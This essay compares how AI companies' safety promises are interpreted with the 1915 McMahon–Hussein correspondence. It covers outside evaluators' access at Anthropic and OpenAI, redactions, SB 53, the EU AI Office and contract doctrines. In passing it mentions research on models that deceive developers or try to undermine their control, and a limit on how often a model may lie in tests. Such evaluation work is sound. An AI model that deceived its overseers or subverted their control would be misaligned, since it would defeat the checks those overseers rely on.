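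"Employee-like" access means little until someone says which employees, since a receptionist and a head of security can have very different access. Anthropic gave a fairly specific answer. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, and their access to internal tools is similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic still decides what those teams can see.

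Anthropic can require redactions within categories of sensitive information that it defined beforehand. It decides whether a passage fits one of them, so this exception has the same weakness as "where appropriate" in the Paris Call. METR's right to tell readers about redactions partly makes up for this. In its October assessment, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and in October it was in early discussions with several other organisations.

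Some of Anthropic's safety documents exist in two versions. In August 2026 Anthropic published a Risk Report, and METR read a private version of it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions' accounts of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic told the public that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version it gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

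The public sentence was a fair summary of Anthropic's best guess, but it omitted the doubt. Similarly, the drafter's version of McMahon's French condition contained a qualification that the recipient's version lacked. The doubt mattered in Anthropic's case because METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Hussein had nobody in Cairo who could read both versions and tell him how they differed, whereas METR could do this for the public, at least for the parts it could discuss.

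On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's October assessment. Pip White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the redacted material could speed up other developers. White accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company kept under review.

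Byrne (2026) wrote back the same day. He accepted that there was a case against publishing the material but argued that this did not justify withholding it from a committee that would read it in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December. His argument is strong, because Anthropic's stated worry is about rival developers and a parliamentary committee is not one. Anthropic could answer that every additional reader makes a leak more likely. Maxton made a similar complaint in 1939 about foreign delegates who could read what MPs could not, but he was questioning a government that answered to the House and had already promised to publish.

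### OpenAI's four assessors

Altman responded to Amodei on 12 September by pledging that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. Later that month OpenAI signed the White House accord, which calls only for an outside auditor or evaluator. OpenAI had therefore made two promises on the same subject, one much stronger than the other.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations, each with its own task. They are METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory; and Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models.

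| Assessor | Task | Particular terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no published results on models that only OpenAI uses |
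| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

The assessors have published much about their terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but cannot request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further restriction: Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Apollo can tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something. OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication.

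Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the most detailed account. Transluce's staff can examine at least one internal-only model and the raw reasoning that models write before they answer. They can ask for more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI approves the staff beforehand and pays for computing, but does not pay Transluce. Disputes can go up to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

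The public will not see those findings in full, or any results about the internal-only model. It also knows the agreements mainly from the parties' descriptions, and Transluce says the agreement "includes" the terms it lists, so there may be others. This is still far more than anyone knew about Bletchley. The clause on refused requests is especially useful because outsiders can normally find out what an evaluator saw, but not what it requested and was denied.

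OpenAI may not have kept Altman's pledge. Transluce wrote that its access is "not comparable" to employee-like access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

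OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and, as Mowshowitz noticed, did not mention Altman's pledge. He thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the accord but not the pledge, which seems right, and he hopes it will lead to something broader. Neither account of Altman's pledge gives a deadline, and Transluce and OpenAI intend a more complete assessment in early 2027, so it is too early to call the pledge broken. But OpenAI has not met it, and judging the programme only against the accord, the weaker promise, makes this harder to see.

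### Four ways to read "access"

Even when a company promises pre-deployment access in writing, it can leave most of what it has promised unclear, because "access" is ambiguous or vague on at least four points.

| Point | A narrow reading | A broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The final candidate for release | Checkpoints throughout training, and models that only the company uses |
| Time | Any time before the launch | Long enough to finish the tests and act on the results |
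| Safeguards | The model as customers will receive it | A version without refusals or filters, with its raw reasoning |
| Publication | The results go to the company | The evaluator publishes without needing approval |

The model version tested matters because a model can be dangerous long before the public can use it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. It also warns that many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which no test of a model alone can assess. "Deployment" is also ambiguous, since it can mean public release or use by the company's own staff. Staff may use a model for months before its release, so a test just before the public launch may come too late to cover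 that use.

OpenAI has let outsiders test some early checkpoints since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*, but this did not guarantee them enough time. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported METR's complaint that it had less time with o3 than with the earlier o1, and that its results might be less complete. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. Both could be right about whether OpenAI had provided access before release, since even a short test counts as access.

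Safeguards affect what a test can show. If a finished model refuses to help an evaluator with a weapon, the evaluator learns that the refusals work, but not what the model could do without them. What it could do matters if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, because a thief can try to remove the safeguards. Tests of an unprotected model, in turn, show little about the protections customers will encounter, so a full evaluation needs both versions. EconoTimes reports a related point about AI agents from Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face. An evaluator who tests the model without the software around it may underestimate the agent, because better software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

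Even the same evaluator has had different publication rights. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company received a private report and approved which non-public information METR could disclose. At Anthropic, METR now has a right to publish, subject to redaction. A company could accurately describe either arrangement as independent evaluation with public results.

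Evaluators who have access also need claims to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that AI companies rarely make structured claims about safety that an outsider could verify or refute. Apollo's work at OpenAI partly answers this objection because it will test four stated claims, including that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. An evaluator can find that claim false, which no one could do with the statement from Bletchley.

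The four points could also explain the conflicting accounts of 2024. Suppose a company had shown the British institute a finished model, with all its filters on, in strict confidence for two days before the launch. The company could truthfully say it had given pre-deployment access, and an official who had expected several weeks with an unfiltered version could truthfully tell a journalist it had not.

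## Whose meaning counts when the parties disagree

The company and the official in that example are both honest, and each uses "access" in a sense the word can have. When the difference matters, somebody has to decide whose meaning counts, and three tests are common. Under the intention test, a promise means what the drafter meant by it. Under the ordinary-meaning test, it means what its words normally mean, whoever wrote them. Under the reasonable-recipient test, it means what a sensible person in the recipient's position would have understood, knowing what the recipient could have known.

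The tests usually give the same answer, which is why most promises cause no trouble. They gave different answers in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, when OpenAI explained what it had meant and its critics pointed to what it had written. Each test has a weakness. Only the drafter has direct evidence of what it intended, and it may remember that in a self-serving way. Anyone can look up a word's ordinary meaning, but that doesn't help when the word has two. The reasonable-recipient test protects people who relied on a promise, but the parties then argue about how much the recipient knew.

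### The three tests in 1939

Five Arab and three British representatives met four times at the House of Lords between 23 February and 16 March 1939. Both sides used all three tests, and neither was entirely consistent.

Two of the men who worked on the British letters later supported Britain's account of what they had intended. In March 1922, while officials were preparing Churchill's White Paper, McMahon wrote to John Shuckburgh, the head of the Colonial Office's Middle East Department, that he had meant to exclude Palestine as fully as the northern coast. He said he had named only the four towns because the Arabs thought them vital, and because he could think of no place farther south important enough to mark a boundary. In a letter to *The Times* in July 1937, he repeated "definitely and emphatically" that he had not meant to promise Palestine, and added that he had every reason to believe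 Hussein understood this. Clayton, who wrote the first drafts of McMahon's letters, said much the same in 1923, but he conceded that officials had thought, "perhaps erroneously", that the opening words of the October letter clearly covered the point.

These statements are evidence, but they were made late and do not fit the earlier record well. McMahon had told London in October 1915 that he was excluding the northern coasts. In March 1919 Clayton had written that Britain was pledged to support an Arab state from which it could not exclude the purely Arab parts of Syria and Palestine. According to the Colonial Office report, the British representatives drew attention to the two men's later statements while admitting that these had no legal weight in interpreting the letters.

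McDonnell replied that McMahon was only the "conduit pipe" for an offer by the British government, so his private intention did not matter. He quoted Lord Halsbury, who had said in a 1902 case that the drafter of a statute is the worst person to interpret it, because he confuses what he meant to do with what his words did. Halsbury declined to write a judgment in that case because he had largely written the law at issue. His reasoning about statutes applies to letters too. McMahon could have remembered his intention perfectly in 1937 and still been wrong about what he had told Hussein.

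The Arab delegates added that if anyone's intention counted, it was Grey's, the foreign secretary who had authorised the letters. They said Grey's speech to the House of Lords in March 1923 showed serious doubts about the government's interpretation. That claim overstates the extracts they attached. Grey said that Britain's wartime pledges were probably inconsistent and that the honourable course was to publish them side by side. He did not say what he had understood the October letter to cover.

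McDonnell preferred the ordinary-meaning test, citing what English lawyers call the golden rule, that words should be read in their ordinary grammatical sense unless this leads to absurdity or contradicts the rest of the document. He thought the letter was plain, and argued that a court may consider the surrounding circumstances only if the language is ambiguous. The British side answered that it is legitimate to consider all the circumstances when wording has caused so much controversy. Britain had the stronger argument, since "districts" does have two meanings and the Arab side had itself relied on the secret de Bunsen report. But considering the circumstances did not guarantee Britain the result it wanted.

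Lord Maugham relied mainly on the reasonable-recipient test, arguing that anyone who knew the politics of the Middle East in 1915 should have realised that Palestine was excluded. He once put this more cautiously, writing that the wording should have suggested to Hussein that Palestine was excluded "or, to say the least, not clearly included". This weaker claim is much easier to defend, but it would defeat Britain's case, because Britain had accepted that Palestine was inside the promised area unless the letters excluded it.

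McDonnell said that Hussein would have needed "a remarkable gift of clairvoyance" to see that Palestine was excluded. The Arab delegates said that during the war Britain dropped thousands of leaflets over Palestine announcing an agreement that secured Arab independence, with a message from Hussein on one side and one from the British command on the other. They added that Britain had recruited volunteers there for the revolt. If so, Britain was at least content for the people of Palestine to read the promise broadly while it needed their help.

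Some evidence pointed the other way. The colonial secretary, Malcolm MacDonald, told MPs in April 1939 that the Hejaz delegation had not claimed Palestine at the 1919 peace conference, and he agreed that this was important (Hansard, 1939). Faisal had asked the conference to set Palestine aside for all the interested parties to consider. He may never have thought Britain had promised it, or he may have judged by 1919 that he could not get it.

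McDonnell also complained that Britain kept changing its grounds, but he overstated the case. By his account, Britain relied only on the Damascus phrase in 1922, turned to French claims before the royal commission of 1937, and raised Palestine's special position only in 1939. But Churchill relied on both the phrase and the French condition in July 1922, in a speech reproduced in COJS's *Excerpt from a Speech for the Colonies, to the House of Commons* (1922). In March 1923 William Ormsby-Gore, a junior minister, cited the "many international and other special interests" in Palestine, according to Hansard (1923). It is fairer to say that Britain had all three arguments early and put less weight on the Damascus phrase as more people were able to read it. That change of emphasis does not make Britain's conclusion false, but it fits badly with the claim that the meaning had been obvious from the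 start.

### How the British reading changed

The government's own papers contradict Lord Maugham's statement to the committee that every British government since 1915 had firmly held that the letters excluded Palestine.

| Date | Reader | Did the letters promise Palestine? | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1916 | Arab Bureau | Yes, subject to French interests | Officials |
| November 1918 | Toynbee | Yes | War Cabinet |
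| December 1918 | Lord Curzon | Yes | Cabinet committee |
| June 1922 | Churchill | No, and Britain had "always" thought so | Public |
| February 1923 | Duke of Devonshire | No, but the wording needs straining | Cabinet |
| March 1923 | Duke of Devonshire | No, because nobody had intended it | Public |
| July 1930 | Lord Passfield | There is a fair case that they did not, but much to say on both sides | Cabinet |
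| August 1930 | Drummond Shiels | There are not sufficient grounds to think so | Public |

Curzon's reading carries particular weight because he was chairing the committee that prepared Britain's position for the peace conference, and he became foreign secretary the following year. He listed the October letter first among Britain's commitments on Palestine and said it had included Palestine in the area that was to be Arab and independent.

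The doubts continued after Young's reinterpretation of 1920. Huneidi's *Was Balfour Policy Reversible* traces them through the Colonial Office's files. In January 1922 an official, S. M. Campbell, wrote that Palestine was geographically inside the promised area. Shuckburgh replied five days later that the office took the opposite view, but that there was enough doubt to make it desirable "not to drag the controversy out into the daylight". Five months later Churchill published his White Paper. In August Herbert Samuel, the high commissioner in Palestine, asked the office to publish McMahon's explanation to end the argument. Shuckburgh, who had meanwhile received criticisms of that explanation, took three months to answer and advised leaving the matter alone.

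In public, Devonshire shifted his argument from the wording of the letters to the intention behind them. He told the House of Lords on 1 March 1923 that there "never was any intention" to include Palestine, although the terms might not have been "expressed in the clearest possible language" (Hansard, 1923). He declined to publish the letters, so his listeners could not judge the language. Later that month he wrote in his diary that the pledges were "quite inconsistent, but luckily they were given by our predecessors".

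By 1930 ministers were less certain even in public. Passfield, the colonial secretary, told the Cabinet that the question was for historians and that no simple, convincing statement was possible. A week later his deputy, Drummond Shiels, told the Commons that there were not sufficient grounds for thinking Britain had pledged Palestine, but that the "ambiguous and inconclusive" letters might have left that impression (Hansard 1930). Shiels had put the burden of proof on those who said that Palestine was included. In 1939 the British side accepted that it had to prove Palestine was excluded, which was probably its most important concession.

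The Arab delegates had no access to these internal papers, though they suggested a search of the Foreign Office's files. Hussein never saw the papers either, so they cannot show what he understood. But they show that British readers who were well informed about the Holy Places and the Suez Canal took the letter to include Palestine. It is therefore hard to argue that any reasonable reader would have taken it to exclude Palestine.

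### A committee without a judge

Lord Maugham held the highest judicial office in England, but he told the committee at the outset that his "sole function" was to explain and advocate the government's views, not to act as a judge. The committee had advocates for both sides but nobody to decide between them.

In the Colonial Office report, the British representatives conceded that the Arab arguments, especially those about the four towns, had "greater force than has appeared hitherto", and that the language excluding Palestine was "not so specific and unmistakable" as people had thought at the time. They still maintained that the letters, properly read, excluded Palestine, and they made no concession on the French condition.

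Whatever the letters meant, both sides agreed it was evident from Britain's other statements, made during and after the war, that Britain could not settle Palestine's future without considering what the people living there wanted and needed. They did not say how much those wishes should count, or what Britain owed the inhabitants as a result.

The royal commission of 1937 had already avoided the question because its members expected to disagree. In April 1939 an MP, Anthony Crossley, asked why the government did not send the letters to the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, the final court of appeal for much of the Empire. MacDonald answered that "no amount of further examination" would change the kind of conclusion the earlier committee had reached. He was probably right about another committee of advocates, but a court would have had to choose a reading and give reasons. However,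 the Arab side might not have trusted a British court to judge a British promise.

Another MP, Tom Williams, asked why nobody had consulted the Jewish delegation. MacDonald replied that the inquiry concerned letters between British and Arab authorities, and that no Jewish authorities had taken part in them. That answer is reasonable if the only question is what the two correspondents meant, but the outcome mattered to many people who had not written the letters.

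### How courts choose a meaning

Contract law in England and the United States mostly uses an objective test, which asks what a reasonable person would have taken a party's words and conduct to mean. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case, a man who had been drinking wrote an agreement to sell his farm for $50,000 on the back of a restaurant bill. He later said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because he had given the buyer good reason to think he was serious. Under this test, McMahon's letter to *The Times* would count for little, and the argument would be about what Hussein knew in 1915.

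Sometimes two meanings are equally reasonable and each party honestly holds a different one. In *Raffles v Wichelhaus* (1864), the parties agreed on a sale of cotton arriving from Bombay on a ship called *Peerless*. Two ships of that name sailed from Bombay, one in October and the other in December. The seller offered the cotton from the December ship, and the buyers refused it because they had meant the October one. The court found for the buyers without giving reasons. Lawyers usually explain the result by saying that the parties shared no meaning, so they had no contract.

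This rule works well for cotton, which the seller can offer to someone else. It would have served Hussein poorly, because he had already fought the war by the time the two meanings became apparent.

Under another rule, *contra proferentem*, courts read unclear words against the party that wrote them. In *Houghton v Trafalgar Insurance* (1954), an insurer refused to pay for a crash because six people had been riding in a car built for five. The policy excluded accidents in which the car carried a "load" greater than it was made for. The English Court of Appeal held that "load" did not clearly cover passengers, so the insurer had to pay. Courts use the rule mainly as a last resort, and most readily when one side wrote the terms and the other could only accept them. The rule would have helped McDonnell in 1939, because McMahon's office had written both of the disputed exceptions, but he did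 not cite it.

Treaties have their own rules of interpretation, in Articles 31 to 33 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under Article 31, the reader must start in good faith from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and take account of later practice that shows the parties agreed on a meaning. Article 32 allows the use of drafting history and surrounding circumstances to confirm that meaning, or to settle it if the result is still ambiguous, obscure or plainly unreasonable. Article 33 gives each authenticated language version equal authority unless the parties have agreed otherwise. If the versions still differ after Articles 31 and 32 have been applied, the reader adopts the meaning that best reconciles them in view of the treaty's purpose.

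The International Court of Justice used this last rule in the *LaGrand* case of 2001. It had ordered the United States to delay the execution of a German citizen, but Arizona executed him anyway. The United States argued that such orders were not binding. The English text of the court's statute refers to measures that "ought to be taken", but the French uses a verb closer to "must". The court held that its orders were binding because their purpose was to protect the parties' rights until it could decide the case.

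McMahon's letters predate the Convention, and historians and lawyers disagree about whether they were a treaty. The Convention's approach is still close to a compromise between McDonnell and Lord Maugham, because it starts with the words and considers the circumstances when the words do not settle the matter. Article 33 would have helped little, because Britain and Hussein had never authenticated either language version.

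### Applying these rules to a company's promise

The contract rules apply directly to AI commitments that are contracts, such as an access agreement with an evaluator or OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. They are harder to apply to a safety framework, because most of its readers give the company nothing in return and so usually have no contract to enforce.

Courts have occasionally held a company to a document of this kind. In *Woolley v. Hoffmann-La Roche* (1985), the Supreme Court of New Jersey held that a staff manual that promised not to dismiss employees without cause could bind the employer, unless the employer had prominently said it was not binding. The court considered what employees could reasonably expect from the manual. But employees keep working in return for such promises, whereas a member of the public who reads a safety framework usually does nothing comparable.

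The *Raffles* rule makes little sense for a safety framework. It protects two people from a bargain that neither agreed to, but if a court applied it here, the company would escape its promise because it had worded the promise badly.

The Vienna rules govern treaties between states, so they do not apply to a company either. A closer parallel in international law is a promise that one state makes alone. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases of 1974, the International Court of Justice held that France was bound by its leaders' public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, even though no other state had given anything in return. In 2006 the UN's International Law Commission drew up principles for such declarations. Under these principles, a declaration binds a state only if it is clear and specific, and it should be read narrowly if its scope is in doubt.

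The restrictive rule, which protects a sovereign state from owing more than it chose to give, is nearly the opposite of reading unclear words against their drafter. The argument for the restrictive rule is weaker when the drafter is a company that had complete control of the wording and hopes to gain customers' trust, or lighter regulation, from its promise. Reading real ambiguities against the company therefore seems fairer, although a court asked to impose a penalty may want the breach to be clear first.

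### California and SB 53

SB 53 makes it unlawful for a large developer to break its own framework, even without a contract. It also bans misleading statements, and intention matters differently under the two duties.

An earlier draft of the ban was simpler. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) summarised the bill that July as barring large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they managed that risk. The summary mentions no exception for honest mistakes. The final law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable, so it combines an intention test, based on what the company actually believed, with an objective test, based on what a sensible company could have believed.

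Suppose the Attorney General sued OpenAI for saying that it had complied with the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's account of what it meant by its framework would help show good faith, and the doubts outsiders expressed in 2025 would help show that its reading was reasonable. But the exemption covers only statements. If the Attorney General sued OpenAI for breaking the framework itself, a judge would still have to decide what the table of safeguards required, and OpenAI's honest belief would not be a complete defense.

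The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also proposed that outside auditors check every year, from 2030, whether developers were following their own safety protocols. Auditors would have had to interpret those protocols even if no one had complained. The legislature left this out of the final law but kept protections for certain employees who report violations. The protections could matter for interpretation, because an employee may know how the company read its own rule before a dispute began. The Arab Bureau's memorandum is useful evidence about Britain for the same reason.

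Under current law, the Attorney General decides whether to bring a case, and a California judge then decides what the framework means. No judge is known to have interpreted such a framework yet.

### Deceptive practices

The US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is important enough to affect their choices. The company need not have intended to deceive anyone. If a claim conveys two meanings to reasonable consumers and one of them is false, the company is liable for the false one.

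This is a version of the reasonable-recipient test that strongly favours recipients. OpenAI could not defend an ambiguous safety claim just by showing that one reading was true. The FTC has used this law to enforce companies' voluntary promises, especially those in their privacy policies. It accused Facebook in 2011 of breaking its privacy promises, obtained an order, and in 2019 imposed a $5 billion penalty for violating that order. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, so enforcement can be slow.

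The FTC would find it harder to bring a case over a safety framework than over a privacy policy, because it would have to show that the promise mattered to consumers, and few people choose a chatbot because of its developer's threshold for cyberattacks. A bank or hospital choosing a model might care more. The FTC's AI cases have mostly concerned exaggerated claims about products. In 2024, for example, it filed a complaint against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". The FTC is not known to have ruled on what a safety framework means. State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their own consumer laws, and in some states customers who have lost money can sue too.

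### Negligence

Someone injured by an AI system can sue its developer for negligence without showing that the developer promised anything. The court asks whether the developer failed to take reasonable care and whether that failure caused the harm. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already have legal force in this way, because American courts consider what is reasonable and not only what is usual in an industry.

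Their example is a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat's owner at fault for not providing a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo the tug had lost. By the same reasoning, an AI company could not defend weak safeguards merely by showing that its competitors' were equally weak.

The case supports a narrower conclusion than theirs. It shows that following common practice does not always protect a defendant. It does not establish that a written standard or a company's own promise defines reasonable care. A framework would more likely be one piece of evidence of what reasonable care required. It could show that the company knew about a danger and considered a particular safeguard practical. The company could reply that it had promised more than reasonable care required, and that courts would discourage ambitious promises if they treated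 every one as a legal minimum.

The exact meaning of a promise therefore matters less in a negligence case. Even if OpenAI's reading of its table were correct, a jury could find that a careful company would have used the safeguards anyway. But a court can decide this only after someone has been harmed, and many cases settle first. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a negligence claim against the chatbot company Character Technologies to proceed after the suicide of a 14-year-old user. The claim concerned the design of a product, not the wording of a safety framework, and the parties agreed to settle before trial.

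### The EU's AI Office

The European Union has given the job of interpretation to a regulator that can act before anyone is harmed. Its AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to assess and reduce the risks. As Kierans and colleagues explain, the Act presumes that a model has the capabilities that put it in this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission supervises the companies through its AI Office, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

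Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed and Meta has refused to sign. Signatories write their own safety frameworks, as in California, but they must give the AI Office an unredacted copy. The office can ask questions, demand documents and evaluate a model itself, so it can ask the company what an ambiguous phrase means before anything depends on the answer.

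The AI Office also judges whether a company has met the duties in the Act, so a company cannot satisfy it merely by offering a plausible reading of its own framework. The EU's courts make the final decision on what the Act means, and they can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The Act has 24 equally authoritative language versions, which the judges may have to compare much as the committee of 1939 did. The EU's courts are not known to have heard a case about a company's safety framework, and the AI Office is not known to have published a decision on what one means.

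## Why wording is left unclear, and what clear wording cannot do

Courts and regulators usually choose a meaning only after someone has relied on an unclear promise. People write such promises mainly because they do not notice a second meaning, because they notice it and prefer to keep it, or because they are promising something about a future they cannot yet describe. A careful second reader can correct an oversight but helps much less in the other two cases.

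### Readers who think everyone agrees with them

People overestimate how many others share their views, a tendency psychologists call false consensus bias. Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson (2008), in *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation*, tested whether this bias affects how people read contracts. They gave each of 120 people queuing at a refreshment stand in a park one of two stories about an insurance claim. In one, workers fell ill after inhaling contaminated sand, and the reader had to decide whether "pollution" had caused the illness. In the other, a ski lodge's dynamite shook a neighbour's house, and the reader had to decide whether "earth movement" had caused the damage. American courts had disagreed about similar cases.

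Half of the readers saw a policy that covered such damage and half saw one that excluded it, to check whether a dislike of insurers affected the answers. Which version they saw made no significant difference. Each reader answered yes, no or "can't decide", and then estimated how many of 100 other readers would give the same answer. The researchers later gave the stories to 64 state and federal judges, using only the policy that excluded the damage.

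| Readers and story | Yes | No | Can't decide | Average overestimate of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 laypeople, pollution | 45% | 42% | 13% | 19 points |
| 60 laypeople, earth movement | 40% | 40% | 20% | 24 points |
| 33 judges, pollution | 12% | 61% | 27% | 26 points |
| 31 judges, earth movement | 23% | 71% | 6% | 15 points |

The laypeople split almost evenly, yet those who answered yes or no expected more than 60% of other readers to agree with them. The judges agreed more often, and those in the majority on earth movement estimated the size of that majority almost exactly. But the four judges who thought the sand was pollution expected about 70% of their colleagues to agree with them, and only 12% did. Most readers in both groups were at least moderately confident.

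The samples were small, and the researchers deliberately chose borderline cases. They expect little disagreement about ordinary ones, such as whether a mudslide is earth movement. The experiment also does not directly test drafters, because the readers had not written the contracts. A drafter who knows what he meant probably finds a second meaning even harder to see. Rereading may not help much, because warning people about the bias did not reduce it in an earlier experiment that Solan and colleagues describe. Other researchers have since repeated the contract experiment on a larger scale and found the bias again, though its strength varied between contracts for reasons they could not explain.

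The phrase about the "districts" of Damascus looks like an oversight of this kind, since no British official seems to have noticed that "districts" could mean "provinces" until Young did in 1920.

Something similar happened inside Anthropic, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) by Holden Karnofsky, who led that year's revision of its safety framework. Staff understood one of the company's security standards in two ways. Some thought Anthropic was aiming to stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing a model's weights, while others thought the standard did not cover such people. Karnofsky considers the stricter aim unrealistic in the time available and thinks the company would probably have met the looser one without some of the measures it built.

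### Promises about an unknown future

Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not specify what the parties must do in every situation. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because people cannot foresee everything, writing down what they can foresee takes time, and a court may be unable to check some of the facts. Oliver Hart, who shared a Nobel prize for his work on the subject, argued that it matters a great deal who has the right to decide what the contract leaves open.

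Lawyers face a related choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour is a rule, because drivers know what it requires before they set out. "Drive at a safe speed" is a standard, because a judge later decides much of what it requires. Rules take more work to write but are easier to apply, so they suit situations that occur often and in similar forms. Standards are better for rare or unfamiliar situations. OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk is a standard, while xAI's limit on how often a model may lie in a test was a rule.

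Anthropic acknowledged this difficulty in the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic (2023) defined level 2, for its models at the time, and level 3, for the next ones, and promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. It compared the process to "building the airplane while flying it" and predicted that any attempt to define all the levels at once would soon be out of date.

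Admitting a gap and setting a deadline to fill it is a sensible way to handle ignorance. But by May 2025, when Anthropic first applied its level 3 safeguards, it had described the capabilities that would require level 4 safeguards and had only outlined the safeguards themselves. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund (2026) note that the company never clearly defined the level 4 standards.

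In a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic also kept the right to fill other gaps. Where the text was "unintentionally ambiguous", the company would follow the judgment of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, and then try to clarify the point in the next version. Somebody has to decide such questions quickly, and it is better to name that person in advance, but the arrangement still leaves Anthropic to interpret its own promise.

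### Unclear wording on purpose

On 4 December 1915 McMahon wrote privately to Lord Hardinge, the Viceroy of India, that he did not take the idea of a strong, united Arab state "too seriously" and did not imagine that the negotiations would "bind our hands" in Arabia. He wrote that Britain had to detach the Arabs from the enemy, and that this was for now "largely a matter of words". To succeed, he thought, Britain should "use persuasive terms and abstain from academic haggling over conditions".

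Historians have used this letter as evidence of bad faith, and it is damaging. McMahon wrote it six weeks after promising to support Arab independence and ten days before he put off answering Hussein's question about Aleppo and Beirut. But Hardinge had objected to the promises about Mesopotamia, so McMahon had a reason to play them down when writing to him. The letter is also weak evidence that McMahon planted a double meaning in "districts", because an official who thinks conditions are academic is more likely to describe a boundary carelessly than to word it so that it has two precise readings.

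The condition about French interests is more suspicious. One of the officials who compared the English and Arabic texts in December 1920 called it "our sheet anchor". The condition had allowed Britain to tell the French that it had reserved their rights, and to tell the Arabs that they would eventually have to come to terms with France in some regions. Both statements were true, but because the extent of those regions was unclear, Britain avoided an argument with either side in 1915.

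The historian Albert Hourani thought the argument over Britain's wartime agreements was impossible to end because "they were intended to bear more than one interpretation". His view fits the French condition better than it fits "districts". There is no good evidence that McMahon noticed the second reading of that word, and he could not have intended it without noticing it.

### The case for constructive ambiguity

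Diplomats sometimes use unclear wording openly, so that parties who disagree can still sign. They call this constructive ambiguity. The best-known example is Resolution 242, which the UN Security Council adopted on 22 November 1967. In a war that June, Israel had captured Sinai and Gaza from Egypt, the West Bank and East Jerusalem from Jordan, and the Golan Heights from Syria.

The British ambassador, Lord Caradon, proposed a text that called for Israeli forces to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict" and affirmed every state's right to live within "secure and recognized boundaries". Israel argued that it could keep some of the land because the English text did not have "the" or "all" before "territories". Arab governments argued that Israel had to leave all of it. They relied on the preamble, which rejects the acquisition of territory by war, and on the French version,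 whose *des territoires occupés* most naturally means "from the occupied territories".

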